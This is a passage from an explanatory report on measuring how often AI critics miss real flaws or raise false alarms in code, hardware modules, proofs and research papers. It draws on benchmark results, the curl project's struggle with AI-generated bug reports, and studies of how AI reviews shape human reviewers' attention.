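The weighted figures come closest to the true ones here, but only by luck. The weights happen to offset the missing reference flaw.

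### Real flaws that are missing from the list

Matching counts the second claim as a false alarm even though the function really does crash on an empty list. If the reference list contains a share *c* of the real flaws that a critic reports, then:

measured precision = *c* × true precision

In the example, *c* is 1/2, so a true precision of 40% becomes 20%. Even a perfect critic would appear to raise false alarms, and a critic would look worse the better it was at finding flaws the annotators had overlooked.

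Reference lists for real code are usually incomplete. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), most benchmarks for automated review rely mainly on comments from human reviewers, which vary in quality and miss issues. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 391 issues that reviewers had raised in 200 code changes. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the models' comments. This added 1,114 valid issues, so the original list contained only about a quarter of the final 1,505.

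Even the longer list may be incomplete. With no extra context from the repository, GPT-5.2 had 47% recall and 7% precision against it, which implies roughly 10,000 comments. The engineers had checked 2,145. Most of the unmatched comments may well be noise, but nobody has looked at them all. The list also favours flaws that language models can find, and five of the six models that supplied candidates were later scored on it.

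Expert lists have gaps too. CodeReviewBench includes 50 code changes with 136 expert-labelled issues. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues grouped the comments from 20 review tools that matched none of these issues, and found 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. They inspected the most common ones and found that many were genuine bugs. Ten tools had reported the same off-by-one error, and five had reported that unsanitised HTML left a page open to script injection. Others were minor points that the annotators may have left out deliberately. Tools with similar training can make the same mistake, so agreement among them doesn't prove that a flaw is real.

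Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues conclude that an incomplete list of flaws makes precision look too low and recall too high. The claim about precision follows from the formula above. The claim about recall holds only if critics catch unrecorded flaws less often than recorded ones, because an unrecorded flaw is left out of both the number caught and the total. Critics often do catch fewer of them, since people tend to record flaws that are easy to see. In the example, however, the critic caught the unrecorded flaw, so measured recall is 50%, lower than the true 67%.

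A reference list can also include entries that don't belong on it. All 20 tools missed six of the 136 expert-labelled issues, and four of those six were minor matters of style. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable. For 50 real bug fixes, Kumar and colleagues generated reference flaws automatically by treating the code that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. They acknowledge that some of these labels may mark tidying-up as bugs. The best F1 on these fixes was 0.066, compared with 0.847 on inserted bugs. They attribute the drop to the larger and messier changes in real projects. But the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.364 on the 50 real changes with expert labels, so the automatic labels probably explain much of the drop.

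### Adjudicating a sample of unmatched claims

When the list of known flaws is incomplete, one option is to report recall alone. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does this, on the grounds that treating every unmatched comment as false would give a misleading precision. But recall alone doesn't penalize a critic for making many guesses.

Checking a random sample of the unmatched claims costs little and allows an estimate of precision. If *m* of a critic's *n* claims match a reference flaw, *u* don't, and a share *s* of the sampled unmatched claims turn out to be real flaws, then:

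estimated precision = (*m* + *su*) / *n*

Suppose a critic makes 1,000 claims and 300 match. Simple matching gives a precision of 30%. If 40 out of 100 sampled unmatched claims are real flaws, the estimate rises to (300 + 0.4 × 700)/1,000, or 58%. The standard error is (*u*/*n*) × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*k*), where *u* of the *n* claims are unmatched and a share *s* of the *k* sampled claims are real flaws. Here it is 3.4 percentage points, so a sample of 100 is enough to distinguish 58% from 30%, but not from 55%. The error will be somewhat larger if many sampled claims come from the same few answers.

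The people who check the sample should see the work as the critic saw it. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments from review tools while looking at the complete code change, including commits made after the review. The experts rated 80 comments only partly accurate. For 55 of those, their explanations showed that a later commit had fixed the problem, so the comment was right when the tool made it. Counting these 55 raised the share of comments that identified real issues from 24% to 60.7%.

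Checking only the claims that several critics share is also a mistake. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for reviews of scientific papers, pools flaws from several reviewers and verifies each one against the manuscript, without giving the verifying model the number of reviewers who raised it. Of the 53 flaws that experts had marked as valid and critical but only one reviewer had raised, the verifier kept 50. A rule requiring two reviewers to agree would have discarded all 53.

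A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw unmatched claims at random from each critic under comparison, and hide which critic made them.
2. Have two people label each claim as a real flaw, a nitpick, nonexistent or undecidable, with a third person to settle disagreements.
3. Check some matched claims as well. In CodeReviewBench's test of its judge, experts rejected 7 of the 53 accepted matches that they could decide.
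4. Report precision twice, with nitpicks counted as errors and with nitpicks counted as correct.
5. Add the confirmed flaws to the reference list and rescore every critic against it. Otherwise only the critic that reported a flaw gets credit for it, and the others escape a miss.

In the example, this would turn up the empty-list crash. Precision would rise to 40% and recall to 67%, the true values.

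### Checking claims without a reference

Outside a test set, there is usually no list of flaws. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hallucinated comments from an automated reviewer at the software company Atlassian, using only the code change. HalluJudge prompts a language model to compare a comment with the change and score the mismatch from 0 to 4. The researchers count a comment as hallucinated if any of its claims lacks full support in the change.

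In one case, the reviewer recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value, which works only if the value is a Java `Optional`. HalluJudge detected that the code already called `.length()` on the same value, so it had to be a string and the advice could not work.

Three researchers judged 32 of 143 comments to be hallucinated. The best version of HalluJudge used Gemini 3 and a prompt that made the model argue for and against the comment before deciding. Its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.85. A simpler prompt reached an F1 of 0.82 at an average cost of $0.009 per assessment, and the best version cost about half a cent more. With only 32 hallucinated comments, each one changes recall by about 3 percentage points.

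The researchers also compared HalluJudge's decisions with Atlassian developers' reactions and report 67% alignment. That figure averages the share of passed comments that had a thumbs-up (69%) and the share of thumbs-up comments that HalluJudge passed (65%). But 66% of all the comments (370 of 557) had a thumbs-up, and the same numbers imply that developers also approved of about 62% of the comments that HalluJudge flagged. HalluJudge's verdict is therefore a poor guide to what developers will like, either because developers often like comments with unsupported claims or because HalluJudge flags many good ones.

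A grounding check also has built-in limits. It passes a nitpick, because the change supports it. It may flag a real problem if the evidence is in another file. It can't measure recall, because it covers only what the critic wrote. It can also miss false claims that take outside knowledge to refute, such as the imaginary `..` attack on the file function.

### Which measure to use

| Decision | Suitable measure |
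|---|---|
| Which critic misses fewer serious flaws? | Recall on reference flaws, reported separately for each severity |
| How much checking will readers have to do? | Precision per claim after adjudicating a sample, with the number of claims per critique |
| Can the critic block work automatically? | Recall and false rejection rate of its verdicts, measured on faulty and sound items |
| Is a new version better for readers overall? | Blind side-by-side comparison by people who have the reference flaws |
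| Should the system show this comment now? | A grounding check, tested first on labelled comments from the same setting |

F1 is missing from the table because none of these decisions gives missed flaws and false alarms equal weight by default. A team that needs a single number can use a version that makes the weighting explicit:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

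Values of β above 1 favour recall, and values below 1 favour precision. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ranked 11 commercial review tools this way, counting a comment as correct if the developer acted on it. CodeRabbit came eighth with β = 0.5 and first with β = 2, while Greptile fell from second to seventh. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools were ranked, including Greptile. Evaluators should therefore choose β before they see the scores.

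Biased scores can still be useful for ranking. The same researchers ranked the 11 tools by developer action and again against the expert list. The two precision rankings had a correlation of 0.69, while the two F1 rankings had essentially none (−0.05). With so few tools, the precision correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.94. An incomplete list may therefore be good enough to tell a precise critic from a careless one, but someone still has to read the unmatched claims to estimate how many of a critic's claims are wrong.

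## How often current models miss real flaws and report false ones

The newest models miss few flaws in short programs and small hardware modules that come with a clear specification, and some also rarely reject sound work. They miss many more flaws in long proofs, real code changes and research papers. The measurements below date from May 2025 to November 2026. Each benchmark uses a different kind of ground truth, so models can't be ranked by comparing figures from different benchmarks.

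### Hardware modules and short programs

Chip designers write code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between a circuit's registers on each tick of the clock. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) tested whether models can review such code without running it. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules in the language Verilog, each with a correct and a faulty implementation of the same specification. In 97 pairs the fault is a mistake that a code-writing model made, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it by hand. Mahmud simulated every module to confirm its label. The reviewing model received the specification and one module at a time, and had to classify the module as correct or buggy.

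Mahmud ran twelve critics, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended reasoning as two. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of those 59 false acceptances. Each of the other eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faults, but their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The last column below applies the precision formula to a workload in which one module in ten is faulty.

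| Critic | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Precision at 10% faulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |

A critic that rejected everything would have a precision of 10% on this workload, so GPT-4.1's verdicts are of little use despite its near-perfect recall. The lowest false rejection rate, 1.8%, is based on 2 wrongly rejected modules out of 114, and the true rate could be a few times higher. Most of the designs come from a public benchmark, and their correct versions may be in the models' training data. The models did better on those designs than on the newer ones, although the newer ones are also longer.

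Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Some critics misapplied a Verilog rule, such as the one that sets the bit width of an expression. Others invented timing or reset requirements that the specification didn't contain, or objected to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog.

Accuracy also depended on whether the critic gave its reason before its verdict. By default the verdict came first, and Gemma 4 31B called one module correct, then explained that the module computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average for three models that normally answer briefly. Telling them to trace the logic step by step helped only if the tracing came before the verdict. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. Jin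 and Chen had found that asking for explanations made models stricter, so asking for reasoning is not enough on its own.

A critic can be right to reject a module but cite a flaw that isn't there. Two model judges, with a third to break ties, checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% named the real defect. The weak critics did worse. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset but blamed a valid construct and never mentioned the reset.

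The pattern is similar for short Python and Java programs. Even with corrected labels, the six models Farrag tested rejected correct programs more often than they accepted buggy ones, though both rates were low.

### Real code changes and security flaws

Both kinds of error become common when the critic reviews a change to a large project. In June 2026, Kumar and colleagues ran two models on 50 real changes for which people had written 136 reference comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 41.2% of the issues in those comments, and 32.6% of its claims matched one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 22.1% of the issues, and 35.3% of its claims matched one.

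Haiku made 172 claims and matched 56 issues, while Sonnet made 85 claims and matched 30. Haiku's 87 additional claims brought 26 additional matches, a hit rate of 30%, slightly below Sonnet's 35%. Sonnet left out claims that were nearly as accurate as the ones it made. Expert lists omit real bugs, so the true precision of both models was probably higher than these figures.

Newer models still miss many real flaws. On Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench (2026), Claude Opus 5 missed many bugs, especially those that human reviewers had also missed.

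Security flaws seem easier to find than other bugs in Kumar and colleagues' own test set of 150 changes. All five models had a recall of about 70% on security flaws, compared with 13% to 25% on logic bugs. Most of the security flaws were familiar kinds that the researchers had inserted, such as SQL injection and passwords left in the code. Four of the five models had the same recall, 69.6%, which suggests that they found the same easy flaws and missed the rest.

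A maintainer can't infer from a critic's 70% recall on familiar flaws how many of its vulnerability reports would be confirmed in triage, where someone tries to reproduce each report and decides whether it is real. Nor can the maintainer infer recall from a high share of confirmed reports, because triage doesn't cover the vulnerabilities the critic missed.

### Mathematical proofs

Proofs have no test suite, so researchers rely on experts to label them. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and graduate level. Experts with doctoral training marked each proof as valid or invalid, and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the proofs in July 2026. Another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

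| Critic | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted, or rejected without an adequate reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 65.0% |

These proofs are harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues preferred ones on which a checking model had given different verdicts in repeated runs. Even so, the models apply different standards. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever did this but accepted most of the invalid proofs.

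On a subset of graduate problems, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across the eleven models). They tended to reject more valid proofs too, so they were stricter critics but not necessarily more accurate.

Changing the prompt can make the same model miss fewer real flaws but report more false ones. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models with three grading prompts in April 2026. With the strictest prompt, which required step-by-step checking, most models missed almost no flaws but rejected many correct competition proofs. That prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and flawed proofs, by more than a quarter.

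Smaller models missed flaws more often than the two large ones, by 13 percentage points on average, but the two groups' false rejection rates were about the same. In one common failure, a model identified a gap in a proof, supplied the missing argument itself, and approved the proof.

Kong and colleagues count an accepted invalid proof as a false positive, while Naik and colleagues count it as a false negative, so readers who compare these studies need to check what each study means by these terms.

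Research-level results are more encouraging but come from few proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones, while plain GPT-5.4 both missed fatal flaws and rejected valid proofs. With only 11 valid proofs tested, the actual rate at which the agent rejects valid proofs could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%.

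One of the agent's three false rejections is also debatable. The agent rejected a proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix, which can be zero by definition. The human expert had relied on an unwritten convention that they are positive in practice. Whether the objection is a real flaw or a nitpick depends on whether a proof may leave that convention unstated.

Experts disagree with each other when grading proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other. A critic's disagreement with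 a single expert is therefore weak evidence that the critic is wrong, particularly when they disagree about severity.

### Research papers

Early results on published papers were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models on the SPOT benchmark of May 2025, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The benchmark counts every claim that doesn't match one of its 91 recorded errors as false. The percentages imply that o3 made roughly 315 claims about the 83 papers, so its precision could not have exceeded 29% even if it had found all 91 errors.

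Incomplete labels don't explain all the unmatched claims, though. Experts examined those claims on a few withdrawn papers and found only one that was right, a wrong unit of measurement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported. Many of the others were plain misreadings. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M and the use of acid at 0.2 M. The optimal range was for the final mixture, while 0.2 M was the concentration of the acid before it was added.

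A later system did much better on part of the same material. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a recall of 89.7% (26 of 29 errors) in June 2026. That figure covers only equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science papers, and the system's developers used their own automated grader. SPOT's overall score also includes duplicated images, none of which o3 found, so the two recall figures don't measure the same thing.

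In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues tested a system built from GPT-5 in which one model looks for objective mistakes and a second discards claims it classifies as false. The researchers examined all 316 claims the system made about 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, for a precision of 83.2%. To estimate recall, they inserted 90 errors into copies of five papers, and the system found 60% of the inserted errors.

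The 83.2% precision includes claims that were true but minor. Of the 316 claims, Bianchi and colleagues judged 86 to be potentially substantive mistakes, which could affect a result or mislead a reader. Another 177 were minor mistakes, and 53 were false alarms. Precision is therefore 83% for an author fixing typos before publication, but 27% for an editor who wants only problems that might change a conclusion. Even 27% may be too high, because the researchers sampled only papers in which the system had flagged at least one substantive mistake, and they judged their own system's output.

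Recall varies widely between current systems. In Litvak's test of November 2026, the worst system caught 30 of the 100 planted errors and the best caught 71. All the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Unlike a wrong number, an omission leaves no text to reread, so a critic has to know what the paper should contain to notice it.

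### Why the rates differ so much

Difficulty matters most for recall. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured recall with false rejections held to 5%. GPT-5 mini, with repeated votes, rejected 82.9% of the flawed proofs in a set of competition problems but only 42.6% in a research-level set. Their OSVerify system raised these figures to 85.7% and 60.0% with the same model.

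They deliberately used weak models, and they chose each rejection threshold on the same proofs they scored, so the 5% cap might not hold on new ones. But the strongest models also miss mistakes in research mathematics. OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years, after human reading and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed to catch it.

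Artificial flaws can make a task look easier than it is. Mahmud compared real model-written bugs with small automatic edits, such as a swapped operator, on the same 42 hardware designs. The critics missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap between real and artificial bugs in software, and the size of the code changes may explain part of it. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 was 0.66 on changes under 10 lines and 0.04 on those over 150. They recommend splitting large changes, but every change under 10 lines in their set had an injected bug and every change over 50 lines was real, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

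Some flaws can't be seen in the material the critic receives. Four of Kumar and colleagues' five models found none of the performance bugs, such as database queries that return an unlimited number of rows. Whether such a query is a problem depends on how much data there is, which a code change rarely shows. Citation errors can also be hard to detect without the cited papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems, including their own, which retrieves the cited papers. Their system led on citation errors in astrophysics but had no clear advantage over the best single model in machine learning, where the models' training seems to cover the literature.

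Running code can settle disputes that critics can't resolve by reading it. Mahmud's model critics had no simulator, so they didn't challenge a misremembered Verilog rule. Farrag describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which five of six models rejected fewer acceptable code patches when they saw official test results, and two then judged every patch correctly. Critics of research proofs usually have no such results.

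Faulty labels distort recall as well as precision. In six of Mahmud's original 120 hardware pairs, the "faulty" module had correct logic and failed its test only because of how the simulator handles timing. Mahmud removed these six pairs, which had accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) manually audited errors that a model had inserted into papers and found that only 82.5% were valid.

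Equally good critics can differ in precision because errors are more common in some material than in other material. Bianchi and colleagues' system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, so almost any paper contains a real mistake for a critic to find. Mathematics benchmarks can also contain many errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI, a research group, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and that human review then found errors in 42%.

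### Which failure dominates

- In short programs and hardware modules with a written specification, most models reject sound work far more often than they miss flaws. For the best critic in Mahmud's test, both errors are rare and about equally common.
- In real code changes, critics miss many bugs and make many claims that match no known bug. The misses are the better-established problem, because some of the unmatched claims are real bugs that nobody recorded.
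- In advanced proofs, most models accept invalid work more often than they reject valid work. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come close to balancing the two, and a strict prompt can make false rejection the larger problem.
- In research papers, critics still miss a large share of planted errors. Among the claims they do make, the best evidence suggests that nitpicks now outnumber hallucinated flaws by about three to one.
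- In vulnerability finding, a recall of about 70% on mostly injected flaws has no matching false-alarm rate, so it doesn't settle which failure is larger.

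## What false alarms cost the people who check critiques

A false claim takes time and attention even if the reader rejects it. A reader who is looking up `abspath` to check the imaginary `..` attack on the file function may overlook the real problem with symbolic links. A reader who believes the claim may reject a sound answer or try to fix code that already blocks the attack.

A false alarm can therefore cost time, attention or a correct judgement. The evidence is strongest for time and weakest for judgement. (Long exposure to false alarms can also dull people's response to true ones, a slower effect called alarm fatigue.)

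### Fabricated reports at curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security vulnerabilities. According to the news site LWN, rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Anyone could give curl's code to a chatbot and submit whatever came back, and the maintainers had to check it.

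In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Stenberg counted 415 reports, of which 64 were confirmed security problems and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other 66% were neither, but the worthless reports had rarely caused trouble because they were easy to recognise.

Two model-written reports from late 2023 show how that changed. The first claimed that the code changes for a vulnerability had leaked before its announcement. The reporter mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg closed the report without much research. The second claimed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for data. It was in good English, gave details and proposed a fix, and the reporter had a decent reputation on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow,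 then asked where it was. The reporter's replies contained more made-up claims, and he closed the report that afternoon.

Stenberg concluded that the better a worthless report looks, the more time it takes to discard. Refuting a claim can also take longer than confirming one. A single input that triggered the overflow would have confirmed the buffer overflow report, but to reject it Stenberg had to satisfy himself that no such input existed. Security reports also take priority over other work, so a false one delays fixes for real bugs.

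Eighteen months later, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg reported that only about 5% of that year's submissions described genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", his term for worthless model-written reports. He suspected that AI was involved in many other bad reports but couldn't be sure, so it isn't clear how much of the decline was due to language models.

Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Eight had arrived in the previous week, which implies 12 to 96 person-hours. Some members of the security team might have only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of a member's curl time for that week.

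If the average report takes *t* hours to check and a share *p* of reports are genuine, then:

checking time per genuine vulnerability = *t* / *p*

At 1.5 person-hours per report, the low end of Stenberg's range, the team would spend 30 person-hours for each genuine vulnerability if 5% of reports were genuine, and 10 if 15% were, as in the bounty's earlier years.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. LWN reports that he added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that in January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, which took the team a good while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. The project closed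 the bounty at the end of that month.

### Better reports and more work

The project also moved its security reports to GitHub, but soon decided this was a mistake. In *curl up 2026*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report still showed signs of AI use. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 15% or 16%, and more of the remaining reports described real bugs.

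Ending the rewards may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better models and tools are a likely common cause.

The team's total work still grew because there were so many more reports, even though higher precision had reduced the checking needed to find each vulnerability. Willison (2026) quotes a post from May in which Stenberg said the team was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate in 2025 and four to five times the rate in 2024. At the earlier minimum of 1.5 person-hours per report, seven reports a week would take at least 10 person-hours to check, and genuine vulnerabilities also need a fix and a public advisory.

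In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg writes that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation, which the reports had crowded out. From 26 October, the project asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that outsiders could help assess them.

A scan in November shows what the false alarms now look like. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

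| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision is 11% for a team that wants only vulnerabilities, and 91% for a team that wants any real bug. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with earlier rates. Many of the bugs involved combinations of options that no user was likely to try. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities, and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

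Ignoring such reports, however, would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed. In September, a researcher at Anthropic using the same scanner found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg notes in a post about rewriting curl in another language that by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. The bounty produced the same number between 2019 and July 2025.

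Stenberg's main complaint now is that reports run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same point several times. He asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, saying briefly what the problem is and what harm it does, and to include a script that triggers the problem. Anyone designing a critic's output could adopt both requests, since they reduce the time needed to check a claim, true or false.

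### Checking a correct review also takes time

Even if a critique contained no false alarms, readers would still have to check it, because they wouldn't know in advance that its claims were true. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this in a controlled experiment. They inserted 48 problems, from misleading documentation to logic bugs, into small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine developers, nearly all working professionals, then produced 72 reviews under three conditions.

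In one condition, developers reviewed the code without help. In the second, they started from a review written by GPT-4, and in the third, from a review that listed exactly the inserted problems. The researchers had written the third condition's review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was generated automatically. Developers could edit or delete the comments they were given and add their own.

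| | No help | GPT-4 review | Correct list of inserted problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean time (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Median time (minutes) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Inserted problems reported (typical) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
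| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

(The issue counts are averages. The number that developers added is the total minus the number they kept.)

The supplied reviews didn't save time. Even developers given an entirely correct list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. Tufano and colleagues attribute the extra time to reading, understanding and double-checking the supplied comments. However, the differences weren't statistically significant, and 24 reviews per condition are too few to show that the help made developers slower.

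The GPT-4 reviews also made more work for the people who had to act on them. The final reviews averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for reviews by unaided developers, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The inserted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other comments averaged 1.6. One of those comments suggested explaining the reasoning behind code that was already fairly clear.

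GPT-4 is an old model, and its prompt was a single sentence asking for a detailed review. A newer critic would probably find more of the serious problems, but readers would still have to check what it found. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers agreed that a review tool had saved them time.

### Attention drawn away from unflagged parts

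Tufano and colleagues also found that developers tended to focus on the code flagged in the supplied review. Those who worked without a supplied review commented on 484 different lines in total, including 263 that nobody in the other conditions mentioned. Those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, although their reviews were much longer, and they added fewer issues of their own.

Some of this is harmless, since nobody needs to write a comment that is already there. The more worrying result concerns the inserted problems. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of them on average, yet developers who started from those reviews typically reported only 50%, the same as developers working alone. If a developer finds half of the problems and GPT-4 independently finds 42%, the two together should find:

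1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71%

People and models tend to find the same easy problems, so the combined figure would be lower than 71% even if developers searched as hard as they did alone. If GPT-4 found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, the combined figure would be 50%. The recall figures alone don't show whether GPT-4 and the developers found the same problems or the developers searched less thoroughly, but the narrower range of lines suggests that they did search less. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a problem was almost zero, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from halving the odds to doubling them.

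Earlier experiments on critics show a similar pattern. Saunders and colleagues found that labelers with a critic's help reported about 50% more flaws in summaries than unaided labelers did. The assisted labelers used about as many model critiques as the total that unaided labelers found, so they must have contributed only about half as many critiques of their own.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones. Mostly accepting and rejecting comments is a reasonable way to remove spurious claims, but it does little to recover flaws that the critic missed.

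True claims can narrow a reader's attention too. Developers given the correct list also commented on fewer lines than those without help, so making a critic more precise won't remove the effect. But false claims draw attention to places where there is no flaw.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own. They acknowledge that this won't save time. It may also be unpopular. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented a model's review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. As a compromise, a team could ask people to review the code before seeing the model's review only when a missed flaw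 would do serious harm.

### Correct judgements changed to wrong ones

A reader can delete false claims from a critique, and contractors working with CriticGPT did so with partial success. On bugs that people had already detected, their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of the unaided contractors. For a given level of comprehensiveness, contractors working with the model made fewer spurious claims than the model alone did at any setting.

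The spurious claims that remained are the closest these results come to evidence that a critic can mislead its reader. Contractors working alone wrote fewer such claims, so contractors in the teams probably let through some that they would not have made themselves. But many may have been nitpicks, which a contractor could keep without believing anything false.

Filtering also didn't make the critiques noticeably more popular. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the figure for CriticGPT alone.

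McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, although CriticGPT's training had focused on it. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate trial without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. That is about four second reviews per downgraded answer with CriticGPT and about seventeen without it.

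This gap may have arisen because the critic picked out answers that were more likely to be faulty, or because its explanations helped reviewers see faults they would otherwise have missed. Both effects are useful, but some reviewers may also have accepted a false criticism. The 24% is based on what reviewers decided, and nobody had an independent list of which answers were faulty.

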